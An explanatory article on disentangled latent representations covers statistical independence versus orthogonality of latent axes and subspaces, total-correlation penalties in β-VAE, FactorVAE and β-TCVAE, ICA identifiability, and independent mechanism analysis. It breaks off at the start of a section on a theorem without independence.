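# Disentangled latent representations: independence between single axes and independence between subspaces

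## What latent axes, factors and subspaces are

A disentangled representation is a machine-learning model's internal code that separates the things that vary in the data, such as an object's position, size and colour. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review that later papers still cite for this goal, argued that the different causes behind natural data tend to change independently of each other, and that a good code should separate as many of them as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Many methods require every number in the code to be statistically independent of, or perpendicular to, every other number. Others place such requirements only between groups of numbers, and let the numbers within a group depend on one another.

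### Codes and factors

Take a collection of small images, each showing one coloured square on a black background. The square can appear anywhere, at any size and in any colour. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but anyone who knew the square's horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour could redraw it. Each of these is a factor of variation, meaning one of the things that vary in the data and that the code should keep apart. (Position could also count as a single factor with two coordinates, and a good deal turns on that choice.)

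Researchers test their methods on a similar collection, *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), which contains images of white squares, ellipses and hearts at 6 sizes, 40 orientations and a 32 by 32 grid of positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so there are 737,280 images and the factors are independent of each other.

An encoder is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an image into a short list of numbers. That list is the latent vector, or code, and each of its coordinates is a latent axis. A decoder turns the code back into an image. Nothing in this setup requires each axis to correspond to a single factor. The encoder might store horizontal position on one axis and size on another, but it could equally store their sum on one and their difference on the other, and the decoder could still recover both without loss.

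An unmixed code is easier to read and edit. If a single axis carries size and nothing else, anyone can read the size off it, and changing that one number and decoding again should give the same square at a different size. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) applies the idea to photographs, with a latent space in which users can alter the look of a material. People also hope that unmixed codes will transfer to new tasks. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that a new task probably depends on only a few factors, so a learner that starts with the factors already separated can focus on the relevant part of the code and learn quickly. In biology, *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate what all experimental conditions share from what is specific to one, so that a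 model carries over to new treatments, patients or species.

The ability to read and edit individual factors follows almost directly from the definition of disentanglement. Transfer to downstream tasks has to be tested, and the evidence for it is weaker. According to *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026), nobody has shown that generative approaches to disentanglement consistently produce representations that help with these tasks.

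### The variational autoencoder

Much of this work builds on the variational autoencoder, or VAE, from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder does not map an image x to a single code z. It outputs a small Gaussian cloud of codes, q(z | x), with a mean and a variance for each axis and no covariance between axes; this is the diagonal Gaussian posterior. Training then maximises

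E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is an average over codes drawn from the cloud. The left-hand term rewards reconstruction, because it is large when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. It pulls every image's cloud towards one fixed distribution, the prior p(z), which is a standard Gaussian whose axes are all independent of each other (a factorised prior). A diagonal posterior does not by itself make the axes independent across the dataset. Each cloud can be free of covariance while the centres of the clouds, taken over all images, line up along a slope.

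In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained models on images of a blurred blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The standard VAE spread these two factors over four latent axes. A β-VAE, which strengthens the pull of the Kullback–Leibler term by multiplying it by a constant β (here 150), used only two. To see this, the researchers encoded an image, moved one latent axis at a time from −3 to 3 with the others fixed, and examined the decoded images. Small steps moved the blob slightly in the β-VAE's images. They usually did the same in the standard VAE's, but at some points the blob jumped or the image broke up into two blobs.

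### Four requirements that people confuse

"Independent" and "orthogonal" appear all over this literature, sometimes as if they meant the same thing. They cover at least four different requirements.

| Requirement | Condition | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated axes | E[ab] = E[a]E[b] | The codes of the whole dataset |
| Statistically independent axes | p(a, b) = p(a)p(b) for all values of a and b | The codes of the whole dataset |
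| Perpendicular directions in the latent space | The inner product of the directions u and v is zero | Two directions and a chosen inner product |
| Perpendicular effects on the output | Small moves along a and along b change the image in perpendicular ways | The decoder, at a given code |

Correlation measures only linear relations, so two axes can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Suppose a model stores the square's hue as a point on a circle, since hues run from red through green and blue back to red. The two coordinates are a = cos θ and b = sin θ, and all angles θ are equally common. Both coordinates average zero, and so does their product, because every point with a positive product has a mirror image with a negative one. The axes are therefore uncorrelated. But they are strongly dependent, because a² + b² = 1. If a is 1, b must be 0, and if a is 0, b can only be 1 or −1.

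Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, do the sum with just four equally likely points, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Again the coordinates are uncorrelated. But a²b² is always zero, while the average of a² times the average of b² is 1/4. Independence rules this out, because it requires

E[f(a)g(b)] = E[f(a)]E[g(b)]

for every pair of functions f and g. Uncorrelatedness asks for the equation only when f and g leave their inputs alone.

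*CaPulse* (2025), a method for finding anomalies in time series, adds an "orthogonality loss" intended to make its representation jointly independent. The justification treats E[ab] as an inner product between two mean-zero variables and correctly concludes that a zero inner product gives E[ab] = E[a]E[b]. However, this equation only shows that the variables are uncorrelated. The hue circle would satisfy the loss even though its two coordinates are dependent.

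### What depends on the inner product

Perpendicularity between directions in the latent space is another separate property, because it need not involve probabilities. The latent axes are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, whatever the data. Requiring perpendicularity therefore constrains only directions found by other means, such as the direction the code moves as the square grows and the direction it moves as the square slides to the right.

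Whether two such directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a hidden vector h that the next layer multiplies by a matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged, but the dot product of two directions u and v becomes uᵀDᵀDv. For example, if D maps (a, b) to (a + b, b), the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, even though the network still computes the same function.

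Cain also tried this on trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors shifted by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. Each vector's list of ten nearest neighbours also changed. On average, 72% of the vectors in either the old or the new list were in both. In a small image network, the average shift in cosine similarity was only 0.05, but the neighbour lists changed by about as much. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) address the problem by computing an inner product from the representations themselves, because they think the ordinary one does not fully capture the representations' geometry. The problem is somewhat smaller for a VAE than for an ordinary hidden layer, since the VAE's prior fixes a scale for the latent space. In general, though, a claim that two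 directions are perpendicular is incomplete without a specified inner product.

Statistical independence does not depend on such a choice. Let A and B be two parts of the code, each made of one or more axes. If A and B are independent, then f(A) and g(B) are independent for any functions f and g, because every function of f(A) is also a function of A, and likewise for B, so the product rule above applies. If f and g are invertible, the converse also holds. Independence is therefore unaffected by whether the model stores the square's size as a side length, an area or a logarithm, or by which coordinates it uses for colour. Uncorrelated variables, however, can become correlated when each axis is transformed separately, even if the transformations are invertible. For example, the two coordinates of the hue circle are uncorrelated, but their exponentials have a covariance of about −0.04.

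Independence breaks when a change mixes the parts. Hyvärinen and Oja start with two independent variables whose values fill a square evenly, and form two weighted sums of them. The sums fill a slanted parallelogram. When one sum is at its highest or lowest value, the point is at a corner, so the value of the other sum is determined.

### Perpendicular effects on the image

The remaining requirement concerns whether different latent axes change the decoder's output in perpendicular directions. When one latent axis changes slightly, each pixel value changes at some rate, and these rates form a vector with one entry per pixel value. The vectors for two axes can then be checked for perpendicularity. Each vector is a column of the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

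Suppose the square is grey with slightly soft edges, and three axes control the position of its centre, its size and its brightness. Moving it to the right darkens the pixels along its left edge and lightens those along its right edge. Growing lightens both edges, so the products of the two changes cancel when summed over the pixels, and the two effects are perpendicular. Brightening and growing both lighten the pixels around the rim, so their effects are not perpendicular, even in a dataset that contains every size at every brightness equally often, where the two factors are independent. Perpendicular effects don't imply independent factors either. If squares further to the right are always brighter, position and brightness are dependent, but their effects on the pixels are still perpendicular.

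Researchers care about this requirement partly because VAEs tend towards it even when it isn't imposed. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives that, for standard Gaussian observations, a diagonal posterior pushes the decoder's Jacobian towards perpendicular columns. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) uses a similar link to explain why VAEs disentangle. The requirement can also be measured. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses a score that is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular and does not change when a column is rescaled.

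### Subspaces, and what data can settle

The two coordinates of the hue circle specify the hue only together, so they form a subspace. A subspace here is a group of latent dimensions treated as one unit, whatever basis the model uses inside it. Some papers call it a block, group or vector. A subspace is irreducible if it cannot be split further under the constraint in question.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of subspaces. Its example is a single object that moves about a grid and changes colour. A representation of this object is disentangled if it splits into subspaces such that each kind of change affects only one of them. This condition concerns how changes affect the code and does not involve probabilities. A subspace may have any dimension and any suitable basis, so colour could take up one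 number for hue or three for red, green and blue. The paper also reports little agreement in the field on whether a factor should have one dimension or several. A later survey, *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), uses the same distinction to sort methods into dimension-wise and vector-wise ones.

*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the statistical version of the idea with scattered points. Points spread evenly over a square have independent horizontal and vertical coordinates, but points spread over the shape of a butterfly do not, because the horizontal coordinate then limits how high or low a point can be. If each point also has a colour unrelated to its position, the two-dimensional position as a whole is still independent of the three-dimensional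 colour as a whole.

Such a constraint is of limited use unless it makes the model's factors identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, up to ambiguities that can be stated in advance. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones, each of which records a weighted sum of the voices. Assuming that the voices are independent is enough to recover them, except for their order, loudness and sign. Doubling a voice and halving its weights, for example, leaves the recordings unchanged. Independence is not enough if both voices have Gaussian distributions, because rotating two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance does not change their joint distribution, and no amount of recording would reveal the right rotation. With subspaces, the aim is only to separate position from colour, and the coordinates within each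 remain unknown.

An independence constraint can apply between all axes or only between subspaces. Methods that constrain all axes typically penalise total correlation, which is zero exactly when the axes are mutually independent. In the butterfly example, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, so a model can bring this penalty to zero only by replacing them with another pair. A constraint between subspaces allows the two coordinates to remain dependent if they share a subspace. However, it does not favour them over any other description of position, and a person or procedure has to decide which axes belong together.

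## Why methods make single axes statistically independent

The case for independent axes starts from the assumption, explicit in *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), that a fixed number of independently varying factors generated every image. A code that gives each factor its own axis will then have independent axes, so Kim and Mnih look for the factors by looking for independent axes.

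If the factors are independent, putting each one on its own axis makes the axes independent. The method relies on the converse, that independent axes must be the factors. This holds, with one exception, when the data are weighted sums of the factors, but not for the flexible nonlinear decoders that VAEs use.

### Codes without redundancy

A code whose axes are all independent is called a factorial code, and researchers wanted such codes long before VAEs existed. In 1989 Horace Barlow and co-workers proposed finding binary codes without redundancy by minimising the sum of the entropies of the individual bits, where entropy measures how uncertain a variable is (a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit). *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) instead trains each unit of the code against a predictor. The predictor learns to guess the unit's value from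 the other units, while the unit is trained to be as hard to predict as possible. Schmidhuber expected this to remove nonlinear as well as linear redundancy, and suggested using the codes to speed up supervised learning and to detect novel inputs. Factorial codes help with novelty detection because the probability of a code is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

Independence also makes codes easier to read and edit. Suppose a model stores the coloured square's size and brightness on two dependent axes, because large squares in its training data are always bright. Increasing the size alone can then produce a code unlike any from training, and the decoder's output for that code is unpredictable. With independent axes, any common size occurs together with any common brightness, so the decoder has trained on codes similar to the edited one.

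None of this shows that an independent axis will be meaningful to a person. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) said there was "no strong evidence linking factorial representations to disentanglement", although it proposed a method based on that link.

### Linear mixtures, where independence is enough

The best support for the link comes from linear independent component analysis, or ICA. Its model is

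x = Az,

where z is a vector of independent sources, A is a fixed mixing matrix and x is what we observe. In the example of the two voices, z holds the voices, x the recordings, and each entry of A gives the loudness of one voice at one microphone. Only x is known. The simplest case has as many recordings as sources and an invertible A.

The order, scale and sign of the sources stay unknown, as they did for the voices. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, puts this in a formula: any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix Λ satisfy

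Az = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹z),

and the right-hand side is again a mixture of independent sources. The identifiability theorem for ICA is that nothing else remains unknown, provided that at most one source is Gaussian.

The scales of the sources cannbe determined, so we can assume that every source has variance 1. A linear transformation can then make the recordings uncorrelated, also with variance 1. The matrix that now connects sources to recordings must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, because only orthogonal matrices keep uncorrelated variables of unit variance uncorrelated and of unit variance. Correlations therefore determine the mixing matrix A only up to a rotation, and we need the independence of the sources to determine that rotation.

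Often it can. Two sources that fill a square evenly become dependent when rotated by 45 degrees, for the same reason as the weighted sums in the slanted parallelogram. But the joint density of standard Gaussian sources is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + … + z_k²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotations preserve that distance, which is why recordings cannot reveal the right rotation of Gaussian sources. Statisticians had long met this problem in factor analysis, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe non-Gaussianity as the ingredient that removes it and leads to ICA.

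The general proof can rest on the Darmois-Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. By this theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables cannot be independent of each other if they share a non-Gaussian variable. One Gaussian source is allowed, because any rotation that mixes it with another source mixes it with a non-Gaussian one. Forré also proves a version that allows Gaussian noise in the recordings, as long as the sources contain no independent Gaussian noise of their own.

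A standard VAE has a standard Gaussian prior, which is exactly the exceptional case. Matching this prior cannot favour one rotation of the latent space over another. (The diagonal posterior can, but through the decoder's geometry and not through independence.)

### Total correlation inside the VAE objective

Total correlation, the usual penalty, measures how far the axes are from independence. For a code z with axes z₁, …, z_d it is

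TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)) = H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z),

where H is entropy. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, give both forms. Two fair bits that always agree have a total correlation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Now take two fair coins and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of these bits are independent, yet the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because any two determine the third. The measure thus catches dependence that a check of every pair would miss. It also contains Barlow's proposal: if a binary code loses no information, H(z) is fixed by the data, and minimising the sum of the separate entropies is the same as minimising total correlation.

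In a VAE, q(z) is the aggregated posterior, the average of the clouds of codes for all N training images:

q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z | n),

where n is the number of an image. Chen and colleagues showed that the ordinary VAE objective already contains the total correlation of this distribution. The Kullback–Leibler term is the average of the logarithm of q(z | n)/p(z). Because the prior factorises, this ratio equals

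[q(z | n) / q(z)] × [q(z) / ∏ q(z_j)] × [∏ q(z_j) / ∏ p(z_j)].

The new factors cancel, so nothing has changed. Taking logarithms and averaging over images and codes gives

average KL(q(z | n) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; n) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

I(z; n) is the mutual information between code and image, which measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about which image it came from. The final sum measures how far each axis's individual distribution is from its prior. Only total correlation measures dependence between axes.

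### β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

β-VAE multiplies the whole Kullback–Leibler term by β, so it penalises all of these parts together. Kim and Mnih trace its main weakness to the mutual information. Penalising dependence is the aim, but a large β also removes information about the image from the code. Reconstructions get worse, and eventually the code no longer holds enough to recover the factors. FactorVAE, which they introduced, and β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, put extra weight on total correlation alone.

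| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on single-axis terms | Estimate of total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | None needed |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | None needed |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | A second network |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | A weighted sum over the batch |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE therefore have the same objective when β = 1 + γ, and Li and colleagues still used this shared form in 2025 to represent methods that aim at full disentanglement. The two methods differ in how they estimate the penalty. The VAE and β-VAE need no such estimate, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one image's Gaussian and a Gaussian prior has a simple formula. Total correlation on its own involves q(z), a mixture of the Gaussians for all the images, and computing it exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every training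 step.

FactorVAE estimates total correlation by comparing real codes with shuffled ones. It draws one code for each image in a batch, then shuffles each axis separately across the batch, so that a code's position might come from one image and its size from another. Shuffling preserves each axis's distribution but removes the dependence between axes. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D(z) that a code is real. For a perfect discriminator, D(z)/(1 − D(z)) equals q(z)/∏ q(z_j), so the average logarithm of this ratio over real codes is the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to train on.

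β-TCVAE does without the second network. The difficulty is that a code drawn from one image's cloud usually has almost no probability under any other image's cloud. An average over randomly chosen images would nearly always miss the one that matters and make q(z) far too small. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the code's own image in the batch and adjust the weights. With M images in the batch, they estimate the average of log q(z) as

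(1/M) Σᵢ log[(1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(z(nᵢ) | nⱼ)],

where z(nᵢ) is a code drawn for image nᵢ. They estimate the distribution of each axis in the same way. The estimator is biased, since its expected value is only a lower bound. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, tested it on nearly Gaussian codes whose total correlation they could calculate. It tended to come out too low. The errors of this and related batch estimators grew with the number of axes, above all when the true total correlation was small, which is where training is supposed to end up.

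Both methods improved on β-VAE in their inventors' tests. Kim and Mnih scored models by holding one factor fixed, encoding a set of images, and checking whether the axis that varied least identified that factor. On dSprites, the best setting of FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and the best setting of β-VAE about 0.73, with similar reconstruction errors. Chen and colleagues used the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the most informative axis carries about a factor than the second most informative axis does. In β-TCVAE, lower total correlation was associated with a larger gap, averaged over 40 runs per setting. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which supports their view that penalizing total correlation produces the disentanglement. β-TCVAE had a high median score on dSprites, but many of its runs scored poorly.

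Kim and Mnih also warned that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. If the encoder gives every image a distribution identical to the prior, total correlation is zero and the code contains no information about the image. Requiring good reconstructions rules this case out, but a code can still keep all the information and mix the factors.

### Nonlinear mixtures, where independence is not enough

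Codes with statistically independent axes always exist if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are then infinitely many such codes, which differ by much more than the order and scale of their axes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 journal article became the standard reference for this result.

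A simple construction makes the point. Take any two dependent measurements x₁ and x₂, such as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and define

g(a, b) = P(x₂ ≤ b | x₁ = a).

The function g(x₁, x₂) gives the rank of the second pixel's brightness among all images in which the first pixel has the same brightness. If brightness varies continuously, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so g(x₁, x₂) is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) determine both pixels. By this argument, either pixel could be called an independent component of the image, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either, because a nonlinear function of one variable can give it any continuous distribution.

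The construction shows that independent axes can be meaningless. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a result that undermines disentanglement more directly. If the true factors z are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere.

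The proof uses the Gaussian exception on purpose:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The ranks are independent and evenly spread.
2. Convert each rank to the value with that rank in a standard Gaussian. The result is a vector of independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate this vector with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians, but each now mixes all the factors.
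4. Undo the conversions of steps 2 and 1, so that every coordinate gets back the distribution of an original factor.

A square with size at the 90th percentile and median brightness has Gaussian values of about 1.28 and 0. Rotating these values by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, so both new coordinates are at about the 82nd percentile. If the size returns to the median and the brightness stays the same, both new coordinates return to the median. The new coordinates are statistically independent, although neither represents size or brightness alone.

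A decoder that first inverts f and then generates the image produces the same distribution of images as the true decoder, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them. Both codes have zero total correlation, so the penalty is the same for both. Linear ICA avoids this problem for non-Gaussian factors because it allows only linear mixing, and f is not linear for such factors.

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so it doesn't rule out methods that make further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues say that disentangling without labels may work in practice if the data have some structure and the model has a built-in preference, or inductive bias, that matches it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) makes assumptions of this kind about how the factors affect the output. The theorem does show that independence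 alone can't determine the axes, so if a β-TCVAE finds size and position, something besides its penalty must have contributed.

### The experiment of 2018 and 2019

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the methods of the time worked in practice. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three other VAE variants: AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information into the code, and DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, which penalise covariances between axes. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on each of seven image datasets, producing 12,600 models. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or a patterned background, and three sets of pictures of objects. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent axes, and they were scored with six measures of disentanglement.

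On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a bad penalty strength and a lucky seed scored higher than a run with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. No method was consistently the best.

This would matter less if one could recognise the good runs, but computing the scores requires the true factors, which a person with unlabelled data does not have. The team compared the scores with quantities that can be computed without labels, including reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, and found no clear pattern. This is compatible with the trend Chen and colleagues reported, because their trend concerned averages over many runs at each setting, which cannot be used to identify the good runs.

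The team also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on labeled data and reusing them on other data. They counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model. A rate of about 50% would mean the choice was useless.

| Where the chosen setting was tried | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, random other score | 62.6% |
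| Random other dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Random other dataset and score | 54.9% |

Codes with higher disentanglement scores also did not consistently need fewer labelled examples for later learning. The team measured this by training classifiers to recover the factors from each model's code, then dividing their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. The team cautioned that models which disentangle unreliably are a poor test of the benefits of disentanglement.

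Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven measures in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, and reached the same main conclusions. They added that the measures differ systematically in their definitions of disentanglement.

These results come from one generation of models, tested on small, mostly synthetic images with a single architecture and code size. The team fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with different strengths. However, the test favoured the methods in one respect, because the true factors in these datasets were independent and evenly distributed, as the argument for independent axes assumes. Violations of that assumption therefore cannot explain the unreliable results. Correlated factors are a further difficulty.

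### Sampled codes and mean codes

In the experiment, a stronger penalty in β-VAE and β-TCVAE lowered the total correlation of codes sampled at random from the encoder's distribution for each image, as intended, on every dataset. But it substantially raised the total correlation of the mean codes, which are the centres of those distributions and the codes people normally use once a VAE is trained. FactorVAE showed a milder version of the same effect.

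The explanation lies in the noise. A sampled code is z = μ(x) + noise, where μ(x) is the mean code for the image x and the noise is separate for each axis. The covariances of the sampled codes are therefore

Cov(z) = Cov(μ) + D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the average noise variance of each axis. Noise leaves the covariance between two axes as it was and increases the variance of each, so the correlation between them shrinks.

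Cheng and colleagues give an extreme example with two Gaussian axes. The mean of the first axis has variance 1, and the mean of the second is always a tenth of the first mean, so it has variance 0.01. The means are perfectly correlated and their total correlation is infinite. Adding noise with variance 0.01 to the first axis and 1 to the second gives both sampled axes variance 1.01 and leaves their covariance at 0.1, so their correlation is about 0.1. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, total correlation is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which here is about 0.005, so a penalty on sampled codes would have almost no total correlation to reduce.

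They also prove a general version for Gaussian means. If the noise on every axis stays between two fixed positive limits, the total correlation of the sampled codes stays below a fixed bound, no matter how large the total correlation of the means becomes.

The second axis in the example is nearly unused, since its value is almost all noise. Correlation ignores scale, so small changes in its mean count as much as large changes in the mean of the first axis. Some of the high values for mean codes may therefore come from axes that carry very little information, which would make those values less alarming than they look. They still matter to anyone who feeds the mean codes into another model, especially one that rescales every axis to the same variance.

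DIP-VAE-I was the exception in the experiment. It penalises the covariances of the means directly, and its mean codes consistently had low total correlation. But Locatello and colleagues measured this by fitting a Gaussian to the codes, which detects only correlations, so the low values do not show that the codes are independent. Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on the noise to a total-correlation method, and adjust it to keep the summed noise variance roughly between 0.01 and 0.04. The samples then stay close to their means, so lowering the total correlation of the samples also lowers that of the means. Their mean codes were much closer to independent. The impossibility theorem still applies to these codes, because f can mix independent means without making them dependent.

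## Orthogonality between axes and what it adds to independence

If independence cannot determine the axes, another requirement must, and one candidate is orthogonality. In principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data by the few directions along which they vary most, orthogonality is only a convention. Recent work on disentanglement treats it as an assumption about how factors act on images, which can rule out codes that independence allows.

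### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on. The code for an image is its list of coordinates along these directions.

When data lie close to a plane in a high-dimensional space, they determine the plane but not the axes used to describe it. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) points out that a linear autoencoder that minimises squared error finds the same plane as PCA, but any invertible change of coordinates within the plane gives the same error if the decoder undoes it. Requiring the axes to be perpendicular and of unit length leaves only rotations and reflections as possible changes. Ordering the axes by variance then fixes the rotation, as long as no two variances are equal.

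PCA coordinates are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and they may not match the factors. If two factors move the data along directions 60 degrees apart, PCA can't return both directions, because its axes are always 90 degrees apart.

### Independent mechanism analysis

For a nonlinear decoder f, the corresponding requirement is that the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular:

(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every code z and all i ≠ j.

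The directions of the columns may still turn from one point to the next.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) proposes orthogonality as an assumption about how the true factors generate data. It starts from the idea in causal inference that the separate mechanisms of a system carry no information about each other. For example, at a party with several microphones, speakers don't choose where to stand based on how another speaker's position affects the recordings. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) calls this independence "nonstatistical" because it concerns the factors' effects, not their distribution. Gresele and colleagues connect it to orthogonality by noting that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

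They measure violations with a contrast,

c(f, z) = Σ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian, here a square matrix. The sum is the logarithm of the volume of a rectangular box whose sides have the lengths of the columns. The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the columns actually span. The two agree only if the columns are perpendicular, and otherwise the contrast is positive. For two columns at 60 degrees it is about 0.14, and it grows without limit as they come together. Reordering the axes or rescaling each one separately leaves it unchanged.

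The contrast rules out some codes that independence allows. One is the construction from ranks, in which a pixel and the conditional rank of its neighbour count as independent components. Gresele and colleagues prove that the contrast of this construction is positive whenever some of the measurements are dependent. If the mixing function preserves angles and some factor is non-Gaussian, they also rule out most of the rotations used in the impossibility theorem. They did not prove that only the true factors have zero contrast. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) describes the known guarantee as only local.

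### Why a VAE's posterior favours perpendicular effects

A VAE adds separate noise to each latent axis, and the decoder turns that noise into errors in the image. Rolínek and colleagues show that these errors depend on the rotation of the code. For a linear decoder with columns c₁ and c₂ and noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², the average squared error from the noise is

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + ‖c₂‖²σ₂².

Less noise would reduce the error, but the Kullback–Leibler term penalizes low noise. In a simplified version of the problem, this term fixes the product σ₁²σ₂², which we can set to 1.

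Their example is a decoder that maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Its columns have squared lengths 50 and 3, so the error is lowest when x gets less noise than y, at 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the outputs without noise stay the same, but the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to about 52.4.

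The original columns are 109 degrees apart. Rotating the code to make them perpendicular lowers the error slightly further, to about 23.2, which is the lowest possible value. This is because rotation preserves the area that the columns span, and for a given area the product of their lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular.

This pressure doesn't always single out one set of axes. If two perpendicular columns have equal length, they stay perpendicular under every rotation of the two latent axes. For example, moving a small square horizontally or vertically changes the image by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, so the noise doesn't favor these axes over the two diagonals.

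Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, extend the explanation to nonlinear decoders with very little output noise, of variance 1/γ² for a large γ. The codes that could have produced a given image then form a nearly Gaussian cloud with covariance (γ²JᵀJ)⁻¹. The encoder's cloud has a diagonal covariance, so it can match this one only if JᵀJ is diagonal, which means that the columns of J are perpendicular. The cost of the mismatch turns out to be the contrast defined above. As γ grows, with the best possible encoder, the VAE objective for an image x approaches

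log p(x) − c(f, z),

where z is the image's code.

The proof assumes an encoder of unlimited flexibility and as many latent axes as outputs, which is far from usual with images. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found a similar pattern after training an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour. During training, the contrast tended to be lower when the latent axes matched the factors better, and in the best run each axis had a correlation of at least 0.93 with its factor. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because it causes problems with symmetrical objects. They suspect that the VAE succeeded because these images roughly satisfy the orthogonality assumption.

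### A theorem without independence

Simon and colleagues go further and make perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor. Their theorem covers general nonlinear decoders and, in one version, dependent factors. The decoder must be invertible and real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Pushing one factor to the end of its range must also not eliminate the effect of another or send the output to infinity.

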